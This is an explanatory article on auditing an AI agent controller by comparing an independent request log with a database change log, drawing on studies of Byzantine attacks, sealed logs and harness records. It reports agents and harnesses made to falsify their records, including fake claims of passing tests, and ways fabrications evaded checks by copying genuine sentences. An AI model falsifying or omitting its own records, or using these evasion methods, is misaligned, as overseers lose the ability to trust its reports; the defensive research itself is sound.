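# Checking an AI agent controller's action log against a replicated database

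## The controller, the database and the possible attacks

An AI agent controller is a service that takes requests from AI agents and their owners, decides whether to allow each request, and writes the result to a database. The people who rely on it normally see only its answers. Suppose Alice's agent starts to misbehave and she asks the controller to revoke it. An attacker who has taken over the controller needs only to drop the request and reply "success". The database still lists the agent as active, other agents can still find it, and Alice has no reason to check. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, carried out this attack on a working system. One of the remedies they propose is to keep one record of what people asked for and another of what the database did, and to compare the two from outside.

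An agent here is a program in which a large language model (LLM) plans and carries out tasks for somebody, sometimes by talking to other agents. Its owner is the human who registered it and is responsible for what it does. The controller receives requests from both agents and owners. The controller's database stores lasting information about who the users are, which agents exist and who may contact whom. Because machines fail, operators usually keep copies of the database on several machines, each of which is called a replica. The controller can also run as several replicas.

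The request log records, in order, the requests sent to the controller and the responses it gave. The change log records, in order, the changes that the database has committed, or made permanent. The verifier is a program outside the controller's reach that compares the two logs. In Alice's case, it finds a revocation answered "success" in the request log, waits briefly for the corresponding change to appear in the change log, and raises an alarm when none does.

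### SAGA and its four protocols

Laws and colleagues attacked SAGA, a registry that governs which agents may contact each other. Syros, Suri and colleagues designed it in *SAGA* (2025) for LLM agents that run on people's own devices. Its central service, the Provider, keeps a table of users and a table of agents and applies the contact rules that owners set, so it is both the controller and the database. Laws and colleagues further divide the controller into a protocol manager, which handles the messages, and an access control engine, which decides who may contact whom, though both are parts of one service rather than separate machines.

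Users and agents interact with the Provider through four protocols. A verifier must know how a request under each protocol should change the database before it can judge the change that was made.

A user first registers by picking an identifier (an email address) and a passphrase, generating a pair of signing keys, and obtaining a certificate for the public key from an outside authority. The controller asks an external identity service to confirm that the applicant is a real human. If that check succeeds and the account does not already exist, the user table gains one row containing the certificate and a one-way hash of the passphrase, which lets the controller check the passphrase later without storing it.

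To register an agent, the controller checks that the agent's name and address are unique and that the owner's signatures are valid, then adds a row to the other table. The row links the agent to its owner and records its device, network address, certificate, public keys, and contact policy, along with the owner's signatures. The public keys include a batch of one-time keys, which SAGA relies on to limit access to the agent. The owner generates these keys in pairs, uploads the public halves, and leaves the secret halves on the agent's device. Another agent needs one of the public halves to open contact, and the controller hands them out one at a time.

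The contact policy is a list of rules, each pairing a pattern of agent names with a budget of one-time keys. For an agent B that wants to reach an agent A, the budget is

Budget(A, B) = −1 if no rule in A's policy matches B, and otherwise the budget of the most specific rule that does.

In an example from Syros and colleagues, one rule allots 15 keys to alice@company.com's calendar agent, another allots 10 to any calendar agent at the company, and a third allots 25 to any agent there. Alice's calendar agent matches all three and gets 15, because the most specific rule applies even when a broader one allots more. A value of −1 means that no rule admits the agent, while zero means that it has used up its keys. An owner can also write −1 into a rule to block a particular agent.

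Alice used the agent management protocol, which lets an owner rewrite the agent's contact policy, upload new one-time keys, reset the access counter (explained below) or deactivate the agent. The controller changes the agent's entry only after checking that the person asking owns the agent.

The remaining protocol covers contact between agents. When B asks to reach A, the controller consults A's policy, then the access counter, which holds the number of keys B may still draw, and then A's stock of keys. If all is in order, it sends B the contact details for A and exactly one one-time key. The database should afterwards show one key fewer in A's stock and a counter lower by one, so that an agent with a budget of 15 has 14 left after its first contact. A refused request should change nothing. (The descriptions of the counter do not quite agree. Syros and colleagues create it when B first contacts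 A and count down from the budget, while Laws and colleagues create it when A registers and have it counting up in one passage and down in another. Either convention would serve, but the verifier has to follow the one in the deployed code, or it will raise an alarm at every contact.)

The two agents then continue without the Provider. They use the one-time key to derive a shared secret, and A issues B an access control token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. B attaches the token to its messages until it expires or reaches the request limit, and only then returns to the Provider for another key. Most of the traffic between agents therefore does not pass through the controller. The two logs can show that B obtained permission to contact A, but they contain none of the messages B then sent.

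### Suppressed, injected and altered actions

Syros and colleagues assumed that the Provider was "honest-but-curious", meaning that it might study the metadata passing through it but would follow the protocol. They also assumed that nobody could tamper with its tables. Laws and colleagues drop both assumptions. They point to insiders at cloud companies, attacks that leak information between programs on shared hardware, and known flaws in container software, which usually runs such services, that let an intruder gain extra privileges. If the controller can deviate from the protocol, the request log and the change log can fail to match in several ways.

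A suppressed action is a request that the controller reports as successful although its change never reaches the database. Alice's revocation is one.

An injected action is a database change that no genuine request produced. Suppose Alice sends no requests one day, but the controller adds a rule to her agent's contact policy that admits Mallory's agent. The change log then contains an entry with no matching request. Alice has received no answer that could make her suspicious, and a check that starts only from users' requests would miss this entry. The verifier therefore also has to trace changes back to requests.

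An altered action is a request whose stored change differs from what the user asked for. In one attack that Laws and colleagues carried out, the controller modifies a new user's password before passing the registration on. The user table gains a row for the right person at the right time, but that person cannot log in. Counting entries would not reveal the alteration, because no entry is missing or extra, so the verifier has to compare contents. It also has to match each request to its row using the action identifier, a unique value that both the request and the resulting change carry. Without this identifier, an altered registration would be hard to tell from a suppressed action alongside an injected one.

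A compromised controller can also do harm while the two logs agree. If it lets a forbidden agent through, then removes one key and lowers the counter, the resulting change is the same as for a permitted contact. To catch this, the verifier must check the controller's decision against the owner's policy. If the controller copies passwords to the attacker, the copying may not appear in either log.

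### Crashes, lies and the limits on the attacker

Replicas were first a defence against crash faults, in which a machine stops. Replicas that apply the same changes in different orders can end up with different data. Raft, a protocol that Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014) presented in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, prevents this by having the replicas elect a leader, which takes every request, gives it a place in a log and sends the log entry to the others. An entry is committed once a majority has stored it, and every replica applies the committed entries in log order. A group of 2f + 1 machines can lose f and carry on, so five machines can lose two. Raft's guarantee of never returning a wrong result covers only "non-Byzantine conditions". In a Byzantine fault, a component may behave arbitrarily, which includes sending false information. The name comes from *The Byzantine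 Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, trying to agree on a plan by messenger. They proved that, with oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the whole. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, put the requirement at 3n + 1 processors for n faulty ones, or 2n + 1 if the processors use digital signatures.

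In the deployment that Laws and colleagues study, the controller is one Raft group and the database is another. It is a little unclear how much of this existed before their work. They write that the SAGA code implements no fault tolerance, and they built their own version on RethinkDB, a database with built-in replication. Yet the conference slides for *SAGA* by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) report throughput measured on Raft groups of three and five machines. Perhaps the public code lagged behind the experiments. Either way, the design is the same and is meant to handle machines that stop.

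The system has 2f + 1 controller replicas and 2g + 1 database replicas. The attacker can control at most f controller replicas and g database replicas. With three replicas in each group, that means one controller replica and one database replica. The replicas under the attacker's control may forge, drop or modify messages, make decisions that violate the contact policy, skip updates, or return stale or invented data.

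The attacker's machines may include the leaders, which makes the model much harsher than one would expect from the number of compromised machines. In Raft the leader handles all client requests, and log entries flow only from the leader to the other machines. A single compromised leader can therefore suppress Alice's revocation without a majority, because the two honest controllers never receive it.

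The attacker controls at most f replicas, so any f + 1 replicas include at least one honest one. If f + 1 replicas present the same log entry, at least one honest replica has recorded it. Laws and colleagues use f + 1 as the quorum, the number of replicas that must agree before the verifier accepts an entry.

The limit is also an assumption about how attackers get in, and arguably a generous one for the controller. It fits an intruder who breaks into one machine, or an insider with access to one data centre. But the controller replicas normally all run the same program, so a flaw or back door in it is present on every one of them and could let an attacker exceed the limit. An administrator whose credentials open every machine could exceed it just as easily.

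The attacker has no control over the verifier. Laws and colleagues assume that it receives both logs in order, through channels that reveal tampering, and that nobody can produce two different actions with the same identifier. They expect the cloud operator to run the verifier, which is sensible when the threat is a compromised controller but does not protect against a dishonest operator.

### Detection, prevention and repair

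All of these methods detect attacks after the fact. To prevent false results from taking effect, Laws and colleagues describe a version of SAGA in which both the controller and the database run a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol. It needs 3f + 1 replicas to withstand f compromised ones, and it commits no change until enough of them have agreed. Even this does not stop a replica from leaking what it can read. The protocol also adds rounds of messages to every operation, which is why they look at methods with less overhead. A verifier that compares logs does not hold up requests, but it can flag a false result only after the controller has answered.

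Once the verifier has identified a compromised component, the operator reinstalls it from a trusted image (a copy of the software known to be good). Owners can pause their agents in the meantime. This may be nearly enough for Alice, because she can resubmit the revocation and it will take effect, but that won't undo any malicious contact her agent made or received in the interval.

Other cases are worse, because a new image replaces the program but keeps the data the attacker left. SAGA allows each human one account, so the user whose password the controller altered may be unable to register again while the corrupted registration remains. If the controller skipped the identity checks, the operator has to verify every user again or compare the whole user table with the identity service's own records. The attacker also still has any stolen passwords, which may work for accounts on other services.

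Laws and colleagues expect their verifier to detect sustained attacks "before meaningful harm can be done". In their experiments it waited 100 milliseconds for a matching entry, which is short compared with the LLMs' thinking time of between 8 and 34 seconds per test task. But they also print a conversation in which Mallory's agent asks Bob's agent for his travel expenses and bank account number in the same message, and Bob's agent supplies both in its first reply. If a compromised controller had let Mallory's agent in, the verifier might well raise the alarm before that reply was sent. But the two agents would by then be talking to each other directly, so reinstalling the controller would not interrupt them, and someone would have to pause Bob's agent.

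## Why a sealed log is not enough, and what a second record adds

A sealed log is one protected by hash chains, signatures or checkpoints that an outside party holds, which are the usual ways to keep anyone from altering a log unnoticed. These protect only entries that already exist, so a compromised controller can do its damage earlier, when it chooses what to write. An operator might still reasonably prefer a single sealed log of everything the controller does, because keeping two logs and a program to compare them is more work.

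### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, the hash, in such a way that nobody can in practice find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. With e(i) for the i-th entry and H for the hash function,

prev(e(i)) = H(e(i − 1)).

Suppose entry 41 of the controller's log records Alice's revocation, and an attacker later changes it into a different request. The hash of entry 41 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 42. The attacker can correct that copy, but this changes the hash of entry 42, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 43, so the attacker has to rewrite every later entry.

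*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents spend, points out that a hash chain contains no secret, so an attacker with access to the whole file can recompute every link and leave a log that passes the check. Changing the last entry is even easier because no later entry holds its hash. An attacker can also cut entries off the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents that help design genomes, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last ten entries looks the same as one that never had them. To detect the cut, someone else has to keep the latest hash and the number of entries.

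The controller can digitally sign its entries with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. This stops an intruder who reaches the storage but not the key from forging entries. It does little against an attacker who takes over the controller, because the controller needs the key for its ordinary work. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) combines signatures with trusted timestamps and an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and still warns that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will expose.

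A checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest hash that the operator gives to an outside party, such as a customer, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. From then on, a rewritten log won't match the copy. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder for AI agents that publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain. After every 100 entries, the recorder hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash is its root. The recorder then joins the root M(t) of group t to the checkpoint of the previous group and hashes the result:

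R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t − 1)),

where ‖ means placing two strings end to end. It publishes only R(t), which is 32 bytes long but commits the operator to every entry so far. To prove later that one entry belonged to a group of 100, the operator needs to supply the entry and about seven hashes from the tree.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed swapped entries at all ten positions, and edits and deletions at all but the last, at the very end of the log. The Merkle trees exposed those two changes. Neither method exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent with itself. The published checkpoints exposed the fork every time. These results follow almost directly from how the hashes are linked, so a small test is probably enough.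 At one entry per second, an attacker has up to 100 seconds to rewrite a group before its checkpoint is published, and publishing costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee blockchain. Groups of ten would cut the attacker's time to ten seconds and raise the cost to about $23.

A checkpoint proves that the entries existed in a particular form by the time the operator published it, but not that they were true or that every event got an entry. Designers of such systems mostly acknowledge this. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals and vouch only for entries that the recorder wrote before an attacker took over the machine. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, describes how a compromised logger could suppress a real message and checkpoint a harmless substitute. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon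 LLM Agents*, assume that attackers cannot modify the software that writes their hash-chained records. That assumption is sensible if the danger is a misled agent, but in SAGA the attacker may control the program that writes the log.

Grades for log quality can obscure the difference between an unaltered log and a complete one. *Auditable Agents* (2026), by Nian, Yuan and colleagues, rates a record's integrity on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained, to digitally signed. A controller that left Alice's revocation out of its log and signed everything else would correctly get the top integrity grade, because the framework measures coverage separately. But a buyer who hears only that the logs are "signed and tamper-proof" could easily assume they are complete.

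### Two histories with the same log

Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether the recorded events happened and whether the records include every event, as in their standard ISA 315. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, apply this distinction to agents and prove that sealing a log cannot establish that it is complete.

Their proof concerns claims that every action of a given kind complied with a policy, for example that every email an agent sent had a person's permission. An auditor applies a rule to the available records and gets a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

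The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may sign it. It may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take. There may also be independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team. They accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.

Now take two histories. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with permission. In the other it also sends email c, without permission, and leaves c out of its log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the log contains a and b in both:

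L₁ = (a, b) = L₂.

An auditor who reads only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the history that includes c, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the one that doesn't, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". Sealing the log doesn't help, because the audited party makes the hashes and signatures from the entries, which are the same in both histories. An outside checkpoint of those entries doesn't help either, because nobody has altered them since and the seals verify in both cases.

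Zhao and colleagues conclude that if an unrecorded violation could always have taken place without changing the independent records, no sound rule can return "supported". To support a claim, the auditor therefore needs independent records in which any violation would have shown up. Contradicting a claim is easier, because one proven violation is enough.

Assuming that the audited party never invents actions doesn't weaken the impossibility result, because a party that only leaves actions out can already defeat the seal, and one that could also invent them would be at least as hard to audit. The assumption matters more when an auditor relies on an entry in the log. Zhao and colleagues can treat an agent's own entry as proof that the action happened, because in their model nobody fabricates entries.

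A compromised controller can hide its actions by fabricating or omitting entries in the request log. Suppose it has added a rule that admits Mallory's agent to Alice's contact policy. It can hide this injected action by logging a request for the rule under Alice's name, so that the verifier finds a request that matches the change. It can hide a suppressed action, such as ignoring Alice's request to revoke her agent, by leaving the request out of the log. The database still lists her agent as active, as it would if she had never asked. In both cases the two logs agree, even though the database replicas are honest and every seal verifies.

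The verifier therefore needs a request log that the controller cannot add entries to or omit entries from. This log has to draw on a source of request data outside the controller, such as network traffic, which Laws and colleagues suggest capturing when they cannot trust the controller's own logs.

### Four emails and three log entries

Zhao and colleagues use a constructed teaching example and did not run an agent. In the example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them to people, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. To make this claim checkable, Zhao and colleagues restrict it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved beforehand.

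The agent keeps a log of its actions, an authorization server logs the permissions it issues, and a mail gateway logs every external delivery. The three logs agree about one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the email to the approved recipient, after computing the attachment's hash itself. For another email, the agent's log contains only a click on a confirmation in its own chat window, and the server has no record of a permission. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim that every external email was authorized.

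The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account.

Without the gateway's record, an auditor would have no reason to suspect that the fourth email existed. Even with that record, the auditor doesn't know who sent the email. The agent may have used a path that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no permission that matches the email, but Zhao and colleagues still classify it as "undecidable" because the policy covers only what the agent sent. A further record, such as one of which program connected to the gateway, could settle the matter.

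For another email in the example, the agent's log names no permission, and the server lost its log for that hour during a move to new storage. This does not establish a violation, because the person may have given permission and the server may have recorded it. A verifier that compares database changes with requests has the same problem whenever one of its logs has a gap. An unmatched entry is evidence of an attack only if the other log is complete for that period.

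The gateway's count is valuable because every external email has to pass through it. If the agent could also send messages through a website, the gateway would miss those. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents among several agents, acknowledges the same limit. It places independent witnesses at five points, including calls to tools and messages between agents, and each witness numbers the events it records on a channel. A deleted event then leaves a gap in the numbers, but only on a channel that a witness covers. The witness also has to assign the numbers, because a controller that numbered its own log could omit Alice's revocation and number the remaining entries without a gap.

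Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, but it does not name an independent party to write the records. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers.

Draft technical standards are more detailed but do not close the gap. Zhao and colleagues examine a September 2026 draft on the identity and authorization of AI agents, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group is preparing. It requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum list of fields includes the requested action without details such as an email's recipient, so a log that met only the minimum could not reveal an altered action. They propose that standards should call for every deployment to name a second writer for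 each kind of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. Two dedicated logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still awaiting approval that month and may go further.

### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

The email example is invented, and the proof doesn't show how common single-writer records are or whether comparing two records works on real software. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in *Hearsay*. They studied the harness, the software that runs an agent. It passes messages between the LLM and its tools, carries out the commands the LLM requests, and writes the record of the run. Like the controller in SAGA, it keeps the record of what it passes on. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove what it did.

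Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind. The other three wrote their own append-only logs, and one of these added a checksum that it also computed itself. An LLM read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit but not this property, so the finding depends on the two models. It also covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes Claude Code, for example.

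They then gave aider, an open-source coding assistant, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record as it worked. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the LLM. In another 14, it added a paragraph in which it claimed to have rerun the tests and passed them all. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because it can detect only edits made after aider wrote them, and nobody had made any.

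An unmodified harness also left things out. SWE-agent, which is widely used for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. When the LLM sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, then saves a record that contains neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls the LLM sent, affecting 19 runs. Each of these records looks orderly and complete. Across 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

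A careful reader who has only the log may notice that something is wrong, but not reliably. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and gave the originals and altered copies to LLMs, one record at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. DeepSeek V4 Pro also flagged 49% of the altered copies, but 20% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. A panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Omissions were especially hard to see, since an omission need not leave anything odd in the record. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones, which is not much of a difference.

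### Comparing the records in both directions

Dai and colleagues made their second record, which they call the ledger, with a logging program placed outside the harness at two boundaries that the harness has to cross. The program copies every request and reply at the connection to the LLM, and it logs every process that starts and every file that changes on the computer where the agent works. Their strictest test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5. In those runs, they confined the harness to a sealed-off network whose only exit was the logging program, and no connection got out any other way. The harness also had no permission to write the program's rows in the ledger.

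A script divides the harness's record into units, each of which is a piece of text from the LLM, the arguments of a tool call, or the output of a tool. It then compares the record R with the ledger L in both directions:

omissions = units in L that are not in R

additions = units in R that are not in L.

Dai and colleagues call the search for omissions the "query" and the search for additions the "reverse check". A rewritten unit counts as an addition because the ledger does not contain its new wording. In the 28 runs where aider wrote falsely, the query found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented paragraphs.

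Checking in the same two directions reveals suppressed and injected actions in SAGA. But unlike units in the ledger and the record, a request and the change it causes do not share the same wording.

The script also needs exemptions for some harnesses, which legitimately write things that never cross either boundary, such as a note that they did not execute an action. Without an exemption, the reverse check would flag these writes as additions. The table gives results for several sets of runs, including runs of two harnesses, cline and opencode, that Dai and colleagues later added to the strictest test.

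| Records | Alterations found | Untouched records that the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand; 1 with all exemptions |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Cline and opencode, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

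Dai and colleagues wrote the comparison rules without using the held-out records, which came from runs with a different LLM. The two checks found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. Three of the missed fabrications repeated text that was already in the ledger. The other two were in parts of the record that the rules do not cover, such as the user's prompt, and an attacker who knew the rules could have put them there deliberately.

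The 37 false alarms matter as much as the 109 detections. Most occurred because the last tool's output in a run never goes back to the LLM, so the record contains a unit that the ledger lacks. Dai and colleagues had specified an exemption for this in advance, but only for one record format. After reading the held-out records, they extended it to two more formats and made a few other additions, which reduced the false alarms to one. Quoting only that final figure would be unfair, because an operator using the original exemptions would have seen an alarm on almost a third of the honest records.

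The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before any of those records existed. The checks found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 untouched records. The query reported omissions in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. To test whether the reverse check was too lax, Dai and colleagues also compared 199 untouched records with the ledger of a different task, and the check flagged every one.

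The drop from 37 false alarms to none is encouraging for the controller, but it required knowing each format's quirks. SAGA has its own, such as the access counter that may count up or down. An operator would need to run the comparison on ordinary traffic and explain the mismatches before treating an alarm as a sign of attack.

### Reused sentences and unseen outputs

Dai and colleagues also gave an LLM the comparison rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without setting off an alarm. The checks caught all 65 fabrications that the LLM wrote as new text, but missed all 35 that it made by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. The reverse check tested only whether a unit appeared in the ledger, so one real event was enough for any number of copies to pass.

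Dai and colleagues repaired the rule by letting each unit in the ledger account for only one unit in the record, except for tool outputs, which some harnesses legitimately store twice. They made this change after the first 50 attempts, and it stopped all of the next 50, even though they had told the attacking model about it. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 untouched records from cline, while the original rule had flagged none of them.

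A compromised controller could exploit the same weakness. Suppose Alice admits Bob's agent on Monday and removes it on Wednesday. On Thursday the controller applies Monday's change again. A verifier that checked only whether Alice had ever requested this change would accept the repeated change. This is one reason the match has to use an action identifier that works only once.

The checks missed some alterations because neither boundary captured the relevant text. The one rewrite they missed in the GPT-5.5 runs changed FAILED to PASSED in the output of the last tool. That output never went back to the LLM, and on the computer's side the ledger held the exit code, a number that reports whether a program succeeded, but not the words the program printed. The reverse check also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, since nothing independent records their origin. The two rewrites that the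 reverse check missed with opencode were in a copy of a file that opencode keeps for display, which no rule covers.

The exit code did help when a harness reported the same false result everywhere. Dai and colleagues had a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the LLM and in its own record. The ledger copies what the harness sends to the LLM, so it contained the same false result and the two records agreed. The false report took effect in 11 of 14 runs. A separate check of the exit codes caught it in all 11 and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs. An independent writer therefore needs some access to the events themselves, because if it only copies what the harness reports, it will copy false reports too.

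Whoever runs the second writer could rewrite its ledger, just as a dishonest cloud operator could tamper with the verifier in SAGA. To check the ledger against a copy the operator did not hold, Dai and colleagues retrieved the LLM provider's stored records of the 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. All of them matched the ledger exactly. When they later added cline and opencode, the provider returned records of only 192 of 268 cline calls and 234 of 316 opencode calls.

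These tests involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with one agent at a time and usually one alteration per record. A controller handles requests from many people at once, and it sits between the database and the users and agents that send those requests. On the database side, the replicas already write the change log on their own machines. On the users' side, the controller may keep the only record. A record of Alice's revocation that depends on a compromised controller is no more reliable than aider's account of its tests.

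## Recording requests where the controller cannot alter them

Three facts determine whether comparing the two logs reveals an attack: whether a user made a request, whether the request log shows it, and whether the database shows the resulting change. The table gives all eight combinations for a request that should succeed and change something, such as Alice's request to revoke her agent.

| User made the request | Request log shows it | Database shows the change | What happened | Do the logs agree? |
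|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Normal operation | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Suppressed action | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | The controller did as asked but left the request out of the log | No |
| Yes | No | No | The controller dropped the request and left it out of the log | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | The controller invented the request and made the change | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | The controller invented the request but made no change | No |
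| No | No | Yes | Injected action | No |
| No | No | No | Nothing happened | Yes |

The verifier compares only the two logs and raises an alarm when they disagree. It therefore misses a genuine request that is absent from both logs and an invented one that appears in both. The controller can cause either fault if it writes the request log itself, so its own log cannot serve as the reference. If an outside party records the requests accurately, the first two columns always match. This leaves only four possible rows, and the comparison judges all of them correctly.

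Someone has to record the requests before they reach the controller's leader replica. In their formal analysis, Laws and colleagues define the request log as the entries that a quorum of controller replicas has committed. But a compromised leader can withhold Alice's request from the other replicas or send them an invented one, which they will store because Raft does not have them check who made the request. A quorum of replicas can therefore hold the same log even if it differs from what users sent.

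### A proxy in front of the controller

Laws and colleagues suggest recording traffic at a trusted web server, at a CGI program (which connects a web server to an application), or at a sidecar proxy, a small program that runs beside a service and relays its traffic. Users connect to SAGA over TLS, the encryption protocol used by secure websites, but the encryption usually ends at or before one of these points, so the recorder can read the messages.

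When Alice's revocation arrives, the proxy writes it to the request log and forwards it to the controller. The controller returns "success", and the proxy records that response beside the request before sending it to Alice. If the controller has dropped the revocation, the verifier now finds an ordinary suppressed action.

The operator has to trust the proxy and the machine it runs on. The proxy is probably easier to secure than the controller because it is small and makes no access decisions, but an attacker who took it over could again produce both cases that the comparison misses. A sidecar often shares a machine with the service it watches, so an intruder who breaks out of the controller's container may reach the sidecar too.

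The recorder can also be much further away. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) considers a company that runs a web application on a cloud it does not trust. A recording device at the border of the company's own network captures its employees' requests and the responses they receive. This record does not depend on the cloud provider's honesty, whereas SAGA's monitoring relies on the cloud operator. But SAGA's users run agents on their own devices, so there may be no single border that all their requests cross.

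Before using the recorded traffic, Tan and colleagues check that it is balanced. Every response must belong to an earlier request, and every request must have one response or a recorded reason for having none, such as a broken connection. The same check would expose some gaps in a proxy's log, but not the loss of both a request and its response.

Requests can bypass the proxy if the controller accepts connections from elsewhere. If such a request changes the database, the verifier finds a change without a recorded request and reports an injected action. If the controller drops the request, it appears in neither log. The operator therefore has to block every other route to the controller, much as Dai and colleagues confined their coding agents to a network with one exit.

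Even if nothing bypasses the proxy, it can't identify who composed a request. In one attack by Laws and colleagues, the controller saved a new user's email address and password to disk. An attacker with Alice's password could log in as her from anywhere and ask to admit Mallory's agent. The proxy would record the request accurately, the database would show the change, and the logs would match, although Alice didn't make the request.

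In their detection experiment, Laws and colleagues recorded requests with a trusted CGI program, and the verifier caught every attack they injected. This is good evidence that a verifier can detect attacks when it has a reliable request log. But all of the attacks took place behind the recorder, so the experiment didn't test how hard the recorder is to bypass.

### Decrypting the traffic with the controller's keys

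Laws and colleagues propose copying the encrypted traffic from the network when the operator can't trust logs made on the controller's machine. For each TLS connection, the client and the controller agree on secret session keys. The controller has to give these keys to the verifier, which uses them to decrypt the copied packets and recover the requests and responses.

The verifier gets the keys from the controller it is checking, but the controller can't use them to alter the contents of the recorded traffic. TLS adds a check value to each piece of data, and the check fails under a wrong key. If the controller withholds its keys or supplies false ones, the verifier cannot decode the traffic, which Laws and colleagues treat as a compromise.

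This method requires trust in the network equipment that copies the packets and in whoever runs it. If the controller withholds the keys for Alice's connection, the verifier knows that a connection took place but not what she asked for or whether the controller did it. The undecodable packets trigger an alarm, which is enough to justify reinstalling the controller. But a fault in the software that delivers the keys would trigger the same alarm, so delivery has to be very reliable. Traffic on a route that the equipment doesn't cover isn't copied, so it can't trigger this alarm.

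### Signed requests

A digital signature can prevent the controller from inventing requests. SAGA's users already have signing keys. If Alice used hers to sign each management request, the verifier could reject any log entry without her valid signature, even if the attacker had her password. The verifier would have to trust her device, which stores her secret key, and the outside authority that certifies which public key is hers. That authority matters most when somebody first registers, because an attacker can generate keys for a user who does not exist.

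In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that authenticates every message a user sends to an agent. The gateway runs on a separate host for which the agent has no credentials. For each message, the user's software computes an HMAC, a hash made with a secret key, over the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the message, the time, and a nonce (a random value used only once). The gateway rejects a message if the HMAC is wrong, if the time is more than 300 seconds off, or if it has seen the nonce before. To use a tool, the agent must quote the identifier of the user's latest verified message. The gateway then allows or denies the call and adds the decision to a hash-chained log on its own host.

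A compromised agent can't alter these records, but they would not be enough for SAGA. The gateway checks each HMAC tag with the same secret key used to create it, so it could forge a message from Alice, as Kodathala acknowledges. If the service that checks the requests may itself be compromised, Alice needs a public-key signature, which the service can check without holding her private key. The user also authenticates only the message, not the tool calls that follow. If Alice writes "tidy up my agents" and the agent tries to delete three of them, the log links the deletions to her message but doesn't show that she wanted them.

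The gateway records only calls that agents route through it. In tests with two agent runtimes (the programs that run an agent), the runtimes' own shell, file and web tools were still switched on, and the model used them without calling the gateway. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and other secrets on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it lacks the credentials to log in.

A signature alone does not stop a compromised controller from replaying an old request. A nonce exposes the replay, provided that the verifier checks the nonce against its own list of used ones.

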